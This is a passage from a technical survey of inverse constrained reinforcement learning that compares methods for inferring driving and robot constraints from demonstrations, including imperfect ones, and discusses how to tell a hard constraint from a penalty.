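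They report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and leads to safer policies. However, its sampling works only when the set of states is finite. Baert and colleagues point out that it does not scale to continuous spaces, and Liu and colleagues call extending BICRL to them an open problem. A variational method from a 2023 benchmark avoids this limitation by using a neural network to approximate the posterior.

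### Choosing the next demonstration

A posterior also shows where another demonstration would help most. For the bridge and the lane, a thousand more trips between the same two places would leave the probabilities at 50 per cent. A single trip with a different start or goal, for which the best route uses only the lane, would give evidence about the lane by itself. Choosing such demonstrations deliberately is called *active learning*, and Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown list it among the main uses of their posterior.

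Choosing questions by uncertainty works only if the uncertainty is measured well. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns unknown rewards and not constraints, compares ways of obtaining a posterior. A variational approximation gave uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing questions, so the researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo. After every new demonstration, they reran it from scratch on all the demonstrations collected so far.

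A posterior over which roads carry a rule also omits what would induce a driver to use a road that has one. After ten drivers have avoided the shortcut, the posterior will assign a probability near one to a rule on that road. An active learner that tracks only this probability will then ask about other roads instead of what would induce a driver to use the shortcut.

### A confidence level set in advance

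In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues let the user set a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. The method should then return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. They object that earlier Bayesian methods return the average constraint, which may be too lax and doesn't become stricter when demonstrations are scarce.

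They start from φ, the share of people who would judge a given trajectory safe. Since nobody knows φ, a neural network gives it a *Beta distribution*, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. The network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and adds up fractional counts for "safe" and "unsafe". The method then replaces φ with a low estimate φ*, chosen so that

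$$P(\phi\ge\phi^{*})=\text{the stated confidence}.$$

With the equivalent of nine safe judgements, no unsafe ones and a flat prior, φ* is 0.79 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.93 at 50 per cent. With 99 safe judgements, φ* at 90 per cent confidence rises to 0.98. The rule therefore becomes stricter as the user requires more confidence and looser as demonstrations accumulate.

The user can apply the same mechanism to check whether they have enough demonstrations. They set a reward that the trained policy has to reach. If the rule learned at the chosen confidence is so strict that the policy falls short, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again, or accepts a lower confidence. For a simulated walking robot at 80 per cent confidence, Subramanian and colleagues found that the method needed more and more trajectories as they raised the required reward from 1,000 to 2,000. A high reward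 doesn't prove that the data suffice, though, because a robot can also earn it under a rule that is too loose, so the check depends on how accurate the confidence estimate is.

Subramanian and colleagues tested that estimate by measuring the rate of constraint violations. At 70 per cent confidence, the rate fell below 30 per cent on four of five simulated robots. The exception was a balancing pole, on which most methods fail. With 150 demonstrations for the walker, violations and reward both fell as the confidence level rose from 30 to 50, 70 and 90 per cent. At 80 per cent confidence, 300 demonstrations gave a higher reward than 100, and violations ended below 20 per cent in each case.

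This is encouraging about the trade-off between caution and reward, but a weak check of the stated confidence. Suppose the learned rule is too loose in six runs out of ten, and in those runs the robot breaks the true rule on a fifth of its trips. The overall violation rate is 12 per cent, well below 30, yet the confidence should have been 40 per cent instead of 70. A direct check would count how often the learned rule was at least as strict as the true one over many sets of demonstrations. For the simulated robots, demonstrations with violations were also filtered out, so those results don't show how the method copes with drivers who sometimes break the rule.

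### Existence, severity and absoluteness

"The shortcut is forbidden with a probability of 95 per cent" could mean that a rule about the shortcut probably exists, or that an existing rule is probably absolute. In both cases the figure expresses uncertainty about the rule, though it is easily misread as a measure of how strict the rule is. The severity of a penalty is an amount of reward, not a probability.

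Suppose that no rule, a penalty of 5 and a hard constraint are equally likely before any drivers are observed. After ten drivers have avoided the shortcut, the probability that some rule exists is above 99.99 per cent, and the probability that it is a hard constraint, given that a rule exists, is 53 per cent. If one driver in a hundred then uses the shortcut, it remains practically certain that a rule exists, but the probability of a hard constraint drops to zero unless the model allows for lapses.

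| Method | Does a rule exist? | How severe is a violation? | Is the rule absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues (2020) | A probability for each possible obstacle | Not estimated | Assumed |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | A probability for each state | One penalty for all rules | Not estimated |
| Subramanian and colleagues | A rule strict enough at a chosen confidence | Not estimated | Not estimated |

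The share φ fits none of the columns. If 60 per cent of people would call a lane change safe, people disagree about where the rule applies, and each of them may regard their own version as absolute. Treating the network's output as this share is also an interpretation, because the training data are demonstrations and contain no judgements about safety. Glazier and colleagues call their ζ a probability, but it belongs with severity.

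BICRL comes closest to the last column because it samples a penalty, but it can't fill it in. It samples only finite penalties, and an absolute rule would need an infinite one, so the probability of such a rule is zero both before and after the demonstrations. To get a nonzero probability, one has to include the hard constraint as a separate hypothesis and give it a positive prior probability.

### A hundred clean trips

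Let h be the prior probability of a hard constraint, and suppose the only alternative is a penalty of w, under which a share p of drivers would use the shortcut. After N drivers have all avoided it,

$$P(\text{hard}\mid D)=\frac{h}{h+(1-h)(1-p)^N}.$$

For a penalty of 5, p is 1.3 per cent, and the chance that 100 drivers all avoid the shortcut is 26 per cent. With even prior odds, the probability of a hard constraint is 1/1.26, or 79 per cent. The table shows how this figure changes with the penalty and the prior odds, which the recordings don't supply.

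| Penalty considered as the alternative | Prior 10% hard | Prior 50% hard | Prior 90% hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 7 | 12% | 55% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the hundred trips barely change the probability that the shortcut is forbidden. A driver facing a penalty of 10 uses the shortcut about once in 11,000 trips, so it is unlikely to appear in a hundred. Two people with the same recordings and the same even prior can therefore report 97 per cent and 50 per cent, only because one compared the ban with a penalty of 4 and the other with a penalty of 10.

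Considering many penalties at once seems fairer, but the result then depends on their range. Suppose half of the prior probability goes to the hard constraint and the rest is spread equally over the whole-number penalties from 1 to 10. After the hundred trips, the posterior probability of the hard constraint is 68 per cent. If the penalties extend to 20, it is 58 per cent, because the added penalties fit the trips almost as well as the hard constraint does. With 10,000 clean trips, the two figures rise to 95 and 67 per cent.

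The estimate of severity has the same weakness. If the designer leaves out the hard constraint and treats every penalty between 0 and 10 as equally plausible, the average penalty after a hundred clean trips is 7.7. With a range of 0 to 20, it is 12.9. The trips rule out small penalties under any reasonable prior, but penalties above about 7 fit the trips almost equally well, so the average depends mostly on the upper limit the designer chose.

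A car that has to act on such a posterior also needs a decision rule. If it maximises expected reward and counts breaking a hard constraint as an infinite loss, any prior probability above zero that the constraint exists will keep it off the shortcut permanently, since clean trips can only raise that probability. A limit like the ε of Chou, Ozay and Berenson is less extreme. If the car accepts at most a 5 per cent chance of breaking a hard constraint, it stays off the shortcut under every entry in the table. At a limit of 20 per cent, it would use the shortcut under two entries, both in the column where the designer initially thought a hard constraint unlikely.

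## Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule, 2021 to 2026

Suppose a camera records a hundred drivers near the closed shortcut, and one of them takes it. That driver may have had bad luck, such as skidding past the barrier on ice, or a lapse, such as missing the sign while talking to a passenger. They may have decided that the time saved was worth the fine. Or they may follow different rules from everyone else, as an ambulance driver does.

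A car that learns from the recording should respond according to why the driver broke the rule. If the driver skidded or missed the sign, the car should stay off the shortcut. If the driver was willing to pay the fine, the car should use the shortcut whenever the gain is large enough. If the driver was in an ambulance, the car should copy them only if it is an ambulance too. The recorded route is the same in all four cases, so the car's response depends on what the learning method assumes.

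Most methods assume something about why a driver broke a rule, without stating it. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one violation gives the rule a likelihood of zero, so a single trip that breaks the rule counts as proof that the rule doesn't exist. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry allow for violations caused by bad luck after the driver accepted a risk. The penalties that Glazier and colleagues infer, and the one in BICRL, imply that the driver weighed the rule against the gain from breaking it. In Gaurav and colleagues' method, the violation uses up part of a budget.

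In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues write that the random element of the maximum-entropy model can represent people's limited rationality and suboptimal choices. But combined with a hard constraint, the model describes drivers who are sometimes careless about travel time but never about the rule. If breaking the rule carries a finite penalty instead, a few inattentive drivers lower the estimated penalty for everybody.

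Mistakes that break no rule can also lead a method to infer the wrong rule. If some drivers take the longer of two detours, for example, the method may infer a mild rule against the shorter one. Gaurav and colleagues expect that their method would learn different constraints from such demonstrations, ones that make the demonstrations optimal.

### A benchmark with rule-breakers

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a common set of tests, some of which include demonstrators who break the rule. Five simulated robots must stay on one side of a line, although crossing it would earn them more reward. In a driving test, a car travels among recorded traffic on German motorways. The constraint is either a speed limit of 144 km/h or a minimum gap of 20 metres. The tests also include small grids, where researchers can compare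 the learned constraints with the true ones.

Even on the motorway, the demonstrators are programs trained with the true rule, because nobody knows which rules the recorded human drivers were following. Liu and colleagues considered a lower speed limit of 126 km/h but found that many recorded cars already exceeded it when the recording began. They score each learner by the share of its trips that contain a violation and by the reward it collects before the first violation.

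They also introduced the variational method mentioned in the previous section. Anwar and colleagues' network gives each state and action a single feasibility value. The variational network gives it a Beta distribution over possible values, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid\zeta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\zeta\mid D)\,\|\,p(\zeta)\big),$$

where ζ stands for the feasibility values, p is their prior and q is the network's approximation to the posterior. The first term favours values that make the recordings probable. The second keeps the network close to the prior unless the recordings give it a reason to move.

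Beta distributions with parameters (3, 7) and (30, 70) both have a mean of 0.3, but the second is about a third as wide. In principle, the width could help distinguish a mild rule from one supported by little evidence. Liu and colleagues use the width to make the learner cautious, by requiring it to satisfy every constraint sampled from the distribution.

The table gives the share of trips with a violation when all the demonstrations obeyed the rule.

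| Test | Imitation method | Simple classifier | Feasibility network | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Balancing pole | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, gap | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The imitation method has the lowest rates on the motorway, but its car often left the road. Its average reward was −19 in one test and −17 in the other, while the other methods averaged between −1 and 5. The variational method has the best overall balance, though it still fails often on the balancing pole and the swimmer. These failures occur before anyone adds a rule-breaker.

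Liu and colleagues created rule-breaking demonstrators by making them take random actions until 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories contained a violation. As that share rose, the learners broke the rule more often and collected less reward. Performance fell most for the imitation method and the simple classifier and least for the feasibility network, though that network also did much worse at 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues report these runs as training curves and leave the design of a robust method to future work.

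The three-route example suggests why the feasibility network might behave this way. (The figures for routes and drivers in this section are illustrative calculations.) If 20 per cent of drivers use the shortcut, the best-fitting feasibility is 0.13. If half do, it is 0.50. If 80 per cent do, it is 1, because even without a rule only 67 per cent would use the shortcut. As violations become more common, the network learns a milder rule instead of identifying them as violations, and eventually it learns no rule at all.

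Random actions are also an extreme kind of lapse. They are no more common when breaking the rule brings a high reward, so the benchmark doesn't show how well any of these methods would work with demonstrators who break the rule on purpose.

### Sorting recordings into piles

Papadimitriou and Brown stop assuming that demonstrators behave well. A person sorts the recordings into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the method looks for rules that would explain the sorting. The reward in state s is

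$$r(s)=\sum_j\big(w^{N}_j+c_j\,w_j\big)\,\phi_j(s),$$

where φⱼ is a feature of the state, such as being inside a certain area, and w^N is its known nominal weight. The switch cⱼ is 1 if there is a rule about the feature and 0 if there isn't, and wⱼ is a negative number that gives the size of the penalty. Unlike in BICRL, each feature has its own penalty as well as its own switch, so the method can estimate separately whether a rule exists and how severe it is.

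The method then compares every recording with every recording in a worse group. With a scaling factor left out, the probability that the person prefers recording i to recording j is

$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j)=\frac{e^{\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\bar R_i-m}+e^{\bar R_j}},$$

where R̄ is the average reward per step and m is a *margin*, which is a number chosen for each pair of groups. Sixty recordings in each of three groups give 10,800 comparisons, although the person only had to sort 180 recordings.

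Without a margin, the ranking contains little information about how much worse one group is than another. If the average rewards differ by 3, the ranking is 95 per cent probable, and a difference of 6 raises this only to 99.8 per cent. With a margin of 2.9, the ranking is 52 per cent probable at a difference of 3 and 96 per cent probable at a difference of 6. A larger margin therefore pushes the search towards larger penalties.

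Papadimitriou and Brown find the rules using the sampling loop described in the previous section. Here, scoring a proposal only requires adding up rewards along existing recordings, without working out how drivers would behave under the proposed rule. On HalfCheetah and the Ant, the method took about an hour or less, compared with about six hours for Gaurav and colleagues' method.

### Penalties of 10 and 100

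Papadimitriou and Brown tested whether the method could distinguish a mild rule from a severe one, which Glazier and colleagues had not tested. A point moves across a flat area towards a goal in the corner. Entering the orange region carries a penalty of 10, and entering the red region a penalty of 100. The method is given the reward for getting closer to the goal and the penalty for each time step, but not which of the four features have rules attached.

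With 60 recordings per group and all margins at zero, the method correctly switched on the two region features and left the other two off. A version without switches wrongly penalized distance from the goal and the passing of time. Papadimitriou and Brown plot the recovered penalties for the two regions, averaged over five runs, and describe them as close to the true ones.

To estimate the red region's penalty better, they added the expert's statement that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. They tried different margins and kept those that reproduced this ratio, which were 0 between good and bad, 2.9 between bad and very bad, and 6 between good and very bad. They report that the penalties improved significantly.

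This is the best evidence so far that a method can recover penalties of different sizes, but some of the information about severity came from the expert's statement. The ratio of four matches the groups' average rewards under the true penalties. A person watching recordings would have to estimate that ratio, and the test doesn't show how well people would do so. Averaging reward per step is also a problem, because a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 10 on a 10-step trip but by only 1 on a 100-step trip.

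Papadimitriou and Brown also placed a penalty beyond a certain point on the track for HalfCheetah and Ant. From 100 good and 100 bad recordings, their method located the boundary with a mean squared error of 0.07 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant. Gaurav and colleagues' method had errors of 70 and 103, so it put the boundary close to where the robots started. It also used 200 recordings, but without labels showing which ones broke the rule. With only 20 recordings of each kind, Papadimitriou and Brown's error on HalfCheetah rose to 51 and varied greatly between runs.

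Sorting the demonstrations removes the need to know why somebody broke the rule. A trip over the shortcut goes into a bad pile whether the driver skidded, missed the sign or was happy to pay the fine. But the method then learns the sorter's rule, even if the drivers think the shortcut is worth the fine and the sorter thinks they should never take it. The method can't fully represent such a ban, because every penalty it samples is finite.

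### Labelling only some of the violations

Sorting every recorded trip takes a lot of work. Two recent methods need only a small collection of trips marked as undesirable and a large unmarked collection. *SafeMIL* (2025) groups short segments from each collection into separate bags and trains a cost function to give a bag from the marked trips a higher average cost than a bag from the unmarked ones.

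Some marked segments will be harmless, since a trip that ends in a violation may begin normally. Grouping segments into bags reduces this problem. Suppose half of the marked segments and a tenth of the unmarked ones contain a violation. The marked bag then has more segments with violations than the unmarked bag 45 per cent of the time if each bag holds one segment, and 97 per cent of the time if each holds ten. The method then uses the cost function to pick out the unmarked behaviour that is probably safe and trains a policy to copy it.

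*OSIL* (2026) also learns a cost from trips marked as undesirable, by estimating how likely a behaviour is to belong among them. Experiments suggest that the method still works when some of the marks are wrong, but it needs many high-reward trips among the unmarked ones. This kind of cost also measures how typical a behaviour is of the marked trips, which may not match how serious the violation is.

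Another option is to give doubtful recordings less weight. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes several ways of doing this when copying behaviour and notes that most existing approaches judge quality coarsely, for instance by weighting whole trajectories. Weighting can help a method that infers penalties. If the one driver in a hundred who used the shortcut is given a weight of one tenth, the best-fitting penalty rises from 5.3 to 7.6. Weighting does not help Scobee and Sastry's method unless the weight is zero, which amounts to deleting the trip, because a forbidden trip has a log-likelihood of minus infinity and multiplying that by any positive weight leaves it unchanged.

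### Drivers with different rules

A trip that breaks one person's rule may be allowed under another's. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, give the example of trucks and cars, which should keep different distances from the vehicle ahead. Their method sorts unlabelled trajectories into types and infers a separate rule for each type.

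The method repeats three steps. First, a neural network estimates how often each type of demonstrator visits each state and action, and the method assigns each trajectory to the type under which it is most probable. Next, it trains a feasibility function for each type, much as Anwar and colleagues did for a single demonstrator. Finally, it trains a policy for each type under the new constraints, with an extra reward for behaving differently from the other types. Trajectories from these policies then improve the estimates in the next round.

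The sorting uses whole trajectories because single steps are often ambiguous. For example, a truck and a car behave much the same on an empty road. But if each step is 1.1 times as likely under one type as under the other, a sequence of 50 such steps is about 117 times as likely under that type.

Qiao and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots. In each test, one type of robot had to stay on one side of a region and the other type on the opposite side. Compared with a single feasibility network, the method cut the violation rate, averaged over the two types, from 75 per cent to 0 for HalfCheetah, from 34 to 0 for the Ant, from 90 to 42 for the swimmer and from 100 to 28 for the walker. The comparison favours the new method, because a single rule could hardly have worked for two types with opposite rules, but it does show that the sorting works without labels. The method also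 recovered when the researchers gave 20 per cent of the trajectories random types in the first round.

The user has to choose the number of types. In a test on a grid, assuming three types when there were two did little harm, but assuming two when there were three left one type with the wrong rule. The tests also assume that every demonstrator obeys the rule of their own type. If a driver misses the sign, the method still has to assign them to a type, and a type with no rule about the shortcut would fit them well.

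Even without lapses, single trips can't show whether drivers have different rules. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers use the shortcut. Everybody might face a penalty of 2.9, or 85 per cent might treat the shortcut as closed while the other 15 per cent have no rule about it and two-thirds of them use it. Both explanations predict exactly the same share of drivers on each of the three routes.

Several trips by the same driver would help distinguish a penalty that everybody faces from a minority with no rule. About 1 driver in 100 will use the shortcut on both of two trips if everybody faces the same penalty, compared with about 7 in 100 if a minority has no rule. Qiao and colleagues' method can't use this evidence as it stands, because it assigns each trajectory to a type separately, without information on which trajectories came from the same driver.

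*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes instead that demonstrators share the same rules but want different things. A delivery driver who uses the shortcut and a tourist who avoids it could be following the same rules, with the tourist preferring the view from the detour. Qiao and colleagues would attribute the difference to a rule that only the tourist follows. Neither assumption is unreasonable, but the choice between them determines much of what the method can find.

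### Unfamiliar steps

A learner also has to act in situations that no demonstrator encountered. Papadopoulos and Vouros argue that judging whole trajectories, as Anwar and colleagues do, can fail in these situations in two ways. One unfamiliar step can make an entire trip count as forbidden, which discourages the learner from trying to return to safety. But a step with a feasibility of about 0.5 may not discourage the learner enough if the reward is high. In the likelihood, a feasibility of 0.5 on the shortcut adds a penalty of only 0.69, and half of all drivers would still use it.

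Their method, SafeQIL, judges each step instead. A network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and the learner receives roughly

$$R=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\ln\phi(s).$$

For a step with a nominal reward of 1, this gives 1 if the state is certainly familiar, 0.15 if φ is 0.5 and about −2 if φ is 0.1. A learner that has left the familiar states can therefore receive positive rewards again by returning to them. Training also lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar state when it exceeds that of a similar demonstrated one, so that the learner doesn't go there for large rewards that it has predicted but never observed.

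Papadopoulos and Vouros had people steer with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the average safety cost followed by the average reward. For the feasibility network, it shows whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

| Task | People | Feasibility network | Variational method | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 43 / −0.5 | 63 / 21.9 | 34 / 5.3 |
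| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 34 / 8.2 | 5 / 26.3 | 29 / 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 146 / −15.8 | 35 / −14.1 | 70 / −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 179 / 1.2 | 56 / −9.1 | 57 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL has a lower cost than the feasibility network in every task, but the lowest cost of all the methods only in the first. The variational method does better at circling. In the last two tasks, both earn negative rewards, while the human demonstrators completed those tasks without violations, so neither has learned the demonstrated behavior.

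These demonstrators never broke a rule, so the results provide little evidence about imperfect ones. Because SafeQIL treats familiar states as safe, the learner would have had less reason to avoid a hazard if some demonstrators had driven through it. The network also can't distinguish states that people avoided from states they had no reason to visit.

### Allowing for lapses

Liu and colleagues suggest modelling demonstrators as following a constraint only with a certain probability, and they call such constraints soft. These differ from penalties and budgets because the rule itself can still be absolute, even though demonstrators don't always follow it.

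In the simplest version, the shortcut is closed, but each driver has a probability ℓ of missing the sign and taking it anyway. The probability that k of N drivers use it is then

$$P(k\mid\text{hard})=\binom{N}{k}\,\ell^{k}(1-\ell)^{N-k}.$$

If the constraint is hard and drivers have a lapse rate of 1 per cent, the chance of exactly one violation among a hundred drivers is 37 per cent. With a penalty of 5 and no lapses, it is 35 per cent. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the hard constraint now has a probability of 51 per cent. A model without lapses would rule out the hard constraint, and its best-fitting penalty would be 5.3. A car that learned this penalty would take the shortcut whenever that gained it more than 5.3, even if the only violation came from an inattentive driver.

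The exact definition of a lapse makes little difference. If inattentive drivers forget the rule and choose as though it didn't exist, a third of them will still take a detour, and the chance of one violation is 34 per cent. Whether drivers who face a penalty can also lapse matters more, and it seems fair to assume they can. With a lapse rate of 1 per cent under both explanations, the penalty of 5 predicts more violations than the camera recorded, and the probability of the hard constraint rises to 62 per cent.

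The assumed rate has a much larger effect. The table gives the probability of a hard constraint when the only alternative is a penalty without lapses and both have equal prior probability.

| Assumed lapse rate | 1 violation in 100, or a penalty of 5 | 9 violations in 100, or a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 20% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 51% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 8% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 49% |

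The last column shows the danger of assuming too high a lapse rate. Suppose the drivers face a penalty of 3, and nine of them deliberately break the rule and pay the fine. If the analyst assumes that 1 per cent of drivers lapse, the recordings favour the penalty over the hard constraint by about 180,000 to 1. If the analyst assumes 10 per cent, the two explanations are almost equally likely, and the analyst may mistake the nine decisions for lapses. If those drivers were taking somebody to hospital, a car that learned the hard constraint would take the detour even with an injured passenger.

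Estimating the lapse rate from the same recordings doesn't solve the problem. The best-fitting rate is the share of drivers who broke the rule, here 9 per cent. With that rate, the hard constraint and the best-fitting penalty predict the same share of drivers for each route, so they fit the recordings equally well.

The rate therefore has to come from another source, which could be a count of mistakes that gain the driver nothing, such as missing their own exit. If the same drivers miss about one exit in a hundred, inattention could explain one trip over the shortcut but is unlikely to explain nine.

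## Telling a hard constraint from a large penalty, 2023 to 2026

If one driver in a hundred uses the closed shortcut, a hard constraint with a 1 per cent lapse rate predicts the same traffic on all three routes as a penalty of 5.3. (The figures for routes and drivers in this section are again illustrative calculations.) Recording more drivers under the same conditions can't separate the two explanations. That requires data on drivers for whom the shortcut is worth more or less than it is here. Most methods don't collect such data, and one line of work suggests they don't need it when learning from a single task.

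### A multiplier with nothing to do

Many of the methods that train a learner search for three things at once: a cost function c, a Lagrange multiplier λ and a policy π. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write the search as a game:

$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\big].$$

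J(π, f) is the expected total of f under the policy π, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner maximizes reward minus λ times cost, and the cost and λ are chosen so that the demonstrator compares as well as possible with the learner. The bracket is at most zero, because the learner could always copy the demonstrator. The budget is the demonstrator's expected cost, so the learner has to be as safe as the demonstrator, who may not be perfectly safe.

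In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth pointed out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that λ and c matter here only through their product. A cost of 1 on the shortcut with a multiplier of 5.3 has the same effect as a cost of 5.3 with no multiplier. If the cost function can be of any size, one can drop λ and solve

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\,r-c)-J(\pi,\,r-c)\big],$$

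which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward known in advance.

The first part of their two-part theorem requires that multiplying an allowed cost function by any non-negative number gives another allowed cost function. Under this condition, the longer and shorter games have the same best value. Setting λ to 1 in the longer game gives the shorter one, so the longer game's best value is at least as high as the shorter game's. For any c and λ in the longer game, λc is an allowed cost in the shorter game, so the shorter game's best value is also at least as high as the longer game's.

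The second part connects this to the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the policy is chosen before the reward. It assumes that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with weights of any size and sign, and that the set of policies is compact (roughly, closed and bounded). The value of a policy then depends only on its average features, and Sion's minimax theorem lets the minimum and maximum be swapped if the set of possible averages is convex. The published proof gets convexity by assuming that each feature's average can vary independently of the others. This assumption is false in general, but the set is still convex if demonstrators can randomise.

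The theorem shows only that the games have the same best value. Under the assumptions of the second part, the known reward r is itself an allowed cost function, and c = r solves both games. This cost cancels the reward everywhere, so no policy does better than the demonstrator's. For the three routes, the costs would be 10, 9 and 8, which fit any recording and give no information about a rule. This problem occurs with or without the multiplier.

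The first condition also excludes some methods from earlier sections. The networks of Anwar and colleagues and of Gaurav and colleagues output values between 0 and 1, so doubling a cost of 0.8 takes it out of that range. Those methods still need the multiplier, because without it the cost function can't grow large enough to deter the learner.

### Five robots without a multiplier

Hugessen and colleagues tested the shorter game on the five simulated robots from the benchmark described in the previous section, with five runs for each robot. Their basic version clips the learned cost to between 0 and 20. An improved version makes three changes:

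- It replaces the clipping with an output that has no upper limit, and penalises the squared cost of the demonstrated steps. This keeps the cost of what demonstrators did close to zero, and so discourages solutions like c = r.
- It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, since the reward stays fixed during training and the cost doesn't.
- It periodically resets the last layer of a network, because networks tend to hold on to what they learned first, which in this case is how to behave without the rule.

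The comparison used four summary statistics for each measure, including the mean and the median. The basic version had significantly fewer violations than the feasibility network on three of the four. The improved version did as well on violations, and it also collected significantly more reward before the first violation on all four. Most of the gain over the basic version came from the first change, especially for the walker. Neither separate networks nor resets helped alone, but together they helped slightly, mainly for HalfCheetah and the balancing pole.

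Hugessen and colleagues also used HalfCheetah demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the trajectories broke the rule. The benchmark's results had suggested that methods with a multiplier cope better with such demonstrations. In this test, the improved version and the feasibility network both ended with almost no violations. The improved version collected more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20 per cent of the trajectories broke the rule. The older imitation method, which has no multiplier, collected no reward. Its failure in the benchmark therefore probably had a cause other than the missing multiplier.

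How much the simplification contributed is harder to tell, because the new method and the older ones used different algorithms to train the learner. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the feasibility network with their own algorithm, it did badly. They conclude only that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be competitive, and note that results varied a lot between runs. The tests also share a weakness with earlier ones when it comes to telling a ban from a penalty, because the hidden rule was always hard and the reward for breaking it never changed.

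### Reusing the learned cost

Liu and colleagues reply in their survey that the difference appears when somebody uses the learned rule elsewhere. Suppose that perfect optimisers always choose a detour worth 9 over a shortcut worth 10. A prohibition explains this. So does a penalty of 1.5, which makes the shortcut worth 8.5. If roadworks then reduce the detour's value to 8, an agent that learned the penalty will switch to the shortcut, while an agent that learned the prohibition will stay on the detour. (The survey gives the example in general form, with a penalty of 1 + η and a detour that falls to 9 − 2η. The figures here are for η = 0.5.)

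The example shows that the two explanations lead to different predictions, but not which explanation is true. If the original drivers did think that using the shortcut was worth a fine of 1.5, they would have switched too, and the agent that stayed on the detour would have misunderstood them.

Hugessen and colleagues had already proposed avoiding the switch the way Baert and colleagues did in their transfer tests, by using the learned cost as a constraint in the new task with a new multiplier. Liu and colleagues object that extracting the cost from a merged reward requires the original multiplier, and that finding it is as hard as solving the constrained problem. The objection is fair for inverse reinforcement learning that returns a single combined reward, but it is weaker here because Hugessen and colleagues keep the known reward separate and learn only the product λc, whose scale the new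 multiplier can correct. Both sides therefore have a workable way to carry a prohibition to a new task.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a constrained problem and a penalised one have exactly the same solution under two conditions. Some policy must stay strictly within the constraint limits, and the demonstrator's objective must include a term, such as entropy, that leaves only one best policy. Without such a term, the constrained solution is only one of several solutions to the penalised problem. For example, suppose a perfect optimiser may take the shortcut on at most one trip in a hundred. The matching multiplier is 1, which makes the shortcut and the detour both worth 9, so in the penalised problem taking the shortcut every time is as good as taking it once in a hundred trips. The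 result doesn't cover an absolute ban, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of the usual problem here, with known constraints and an unknown reward, but their warning against merging reward and constraints applies to both problems. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between actions worth 0 and 2, and a rule limits the better action to 75 per cent of choices, which the agent reaches. An observer who ignores the rule will infer that the better action is worth only about 1.1 more than the other. If the rule is then removed, the observer will still predict 75 per cent, but the agent will choose the better action 88 per cent of the time.

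They measured the same effect on a grid of 36 cells. When every cell could have its own reward, one learner inferred a reward while ignoring two known constraints. That reward worked fairly well while the constraints remained, with a loss of 0.01 compared with the best possible policy, but the loss rose to 0.59 after the researchers lifted them. A learner that took the constraints into account had a loss of 0.0017 after the same change.

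Their main theorem is that an inferred reward works for every budget and for all small changes in how actions lead to new states exactly when the demonstrations determine the reward completely, apart from an added constant. One set of demonstrations never determines the reward this fully if every state and action can have its own reward. The reward must therefore be restricted, for example by allowing it to be nonzero only in cells at the edge of the grid.

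### Raising the stakes

The survey's example can be turned into a test. Instead of asking what a learner would do after the roadworks, one can record what the demonstrators do. Suppose the shortcut becomes better by 5, so that it is worth 15, and nothing else changes. Under a penalty w, the share of drivers who use it is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w-g}},$$

where g, the shortcut's advantage over the two detours combined, rises from 0.69 to 5.69. With a penalty of 5.3, the share rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent. With a hard constraint and a 1 per cent lapse rate, it stays at 1 per cent.

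| Value of the shortcut | Penalty of 5.3 | Penalty of 10 | Hard constraint, 1% lapses | Budget of 1 trip in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 15 | 60% | 1.3% | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 67% | 1% | 1% |

Few recordings are needed to tell the hard constraint from the penalty. If the next four drivers all avoid a shortcut worth 15, their choices favour the hard constraint over the penalty of 5.3 by 36 to 1.

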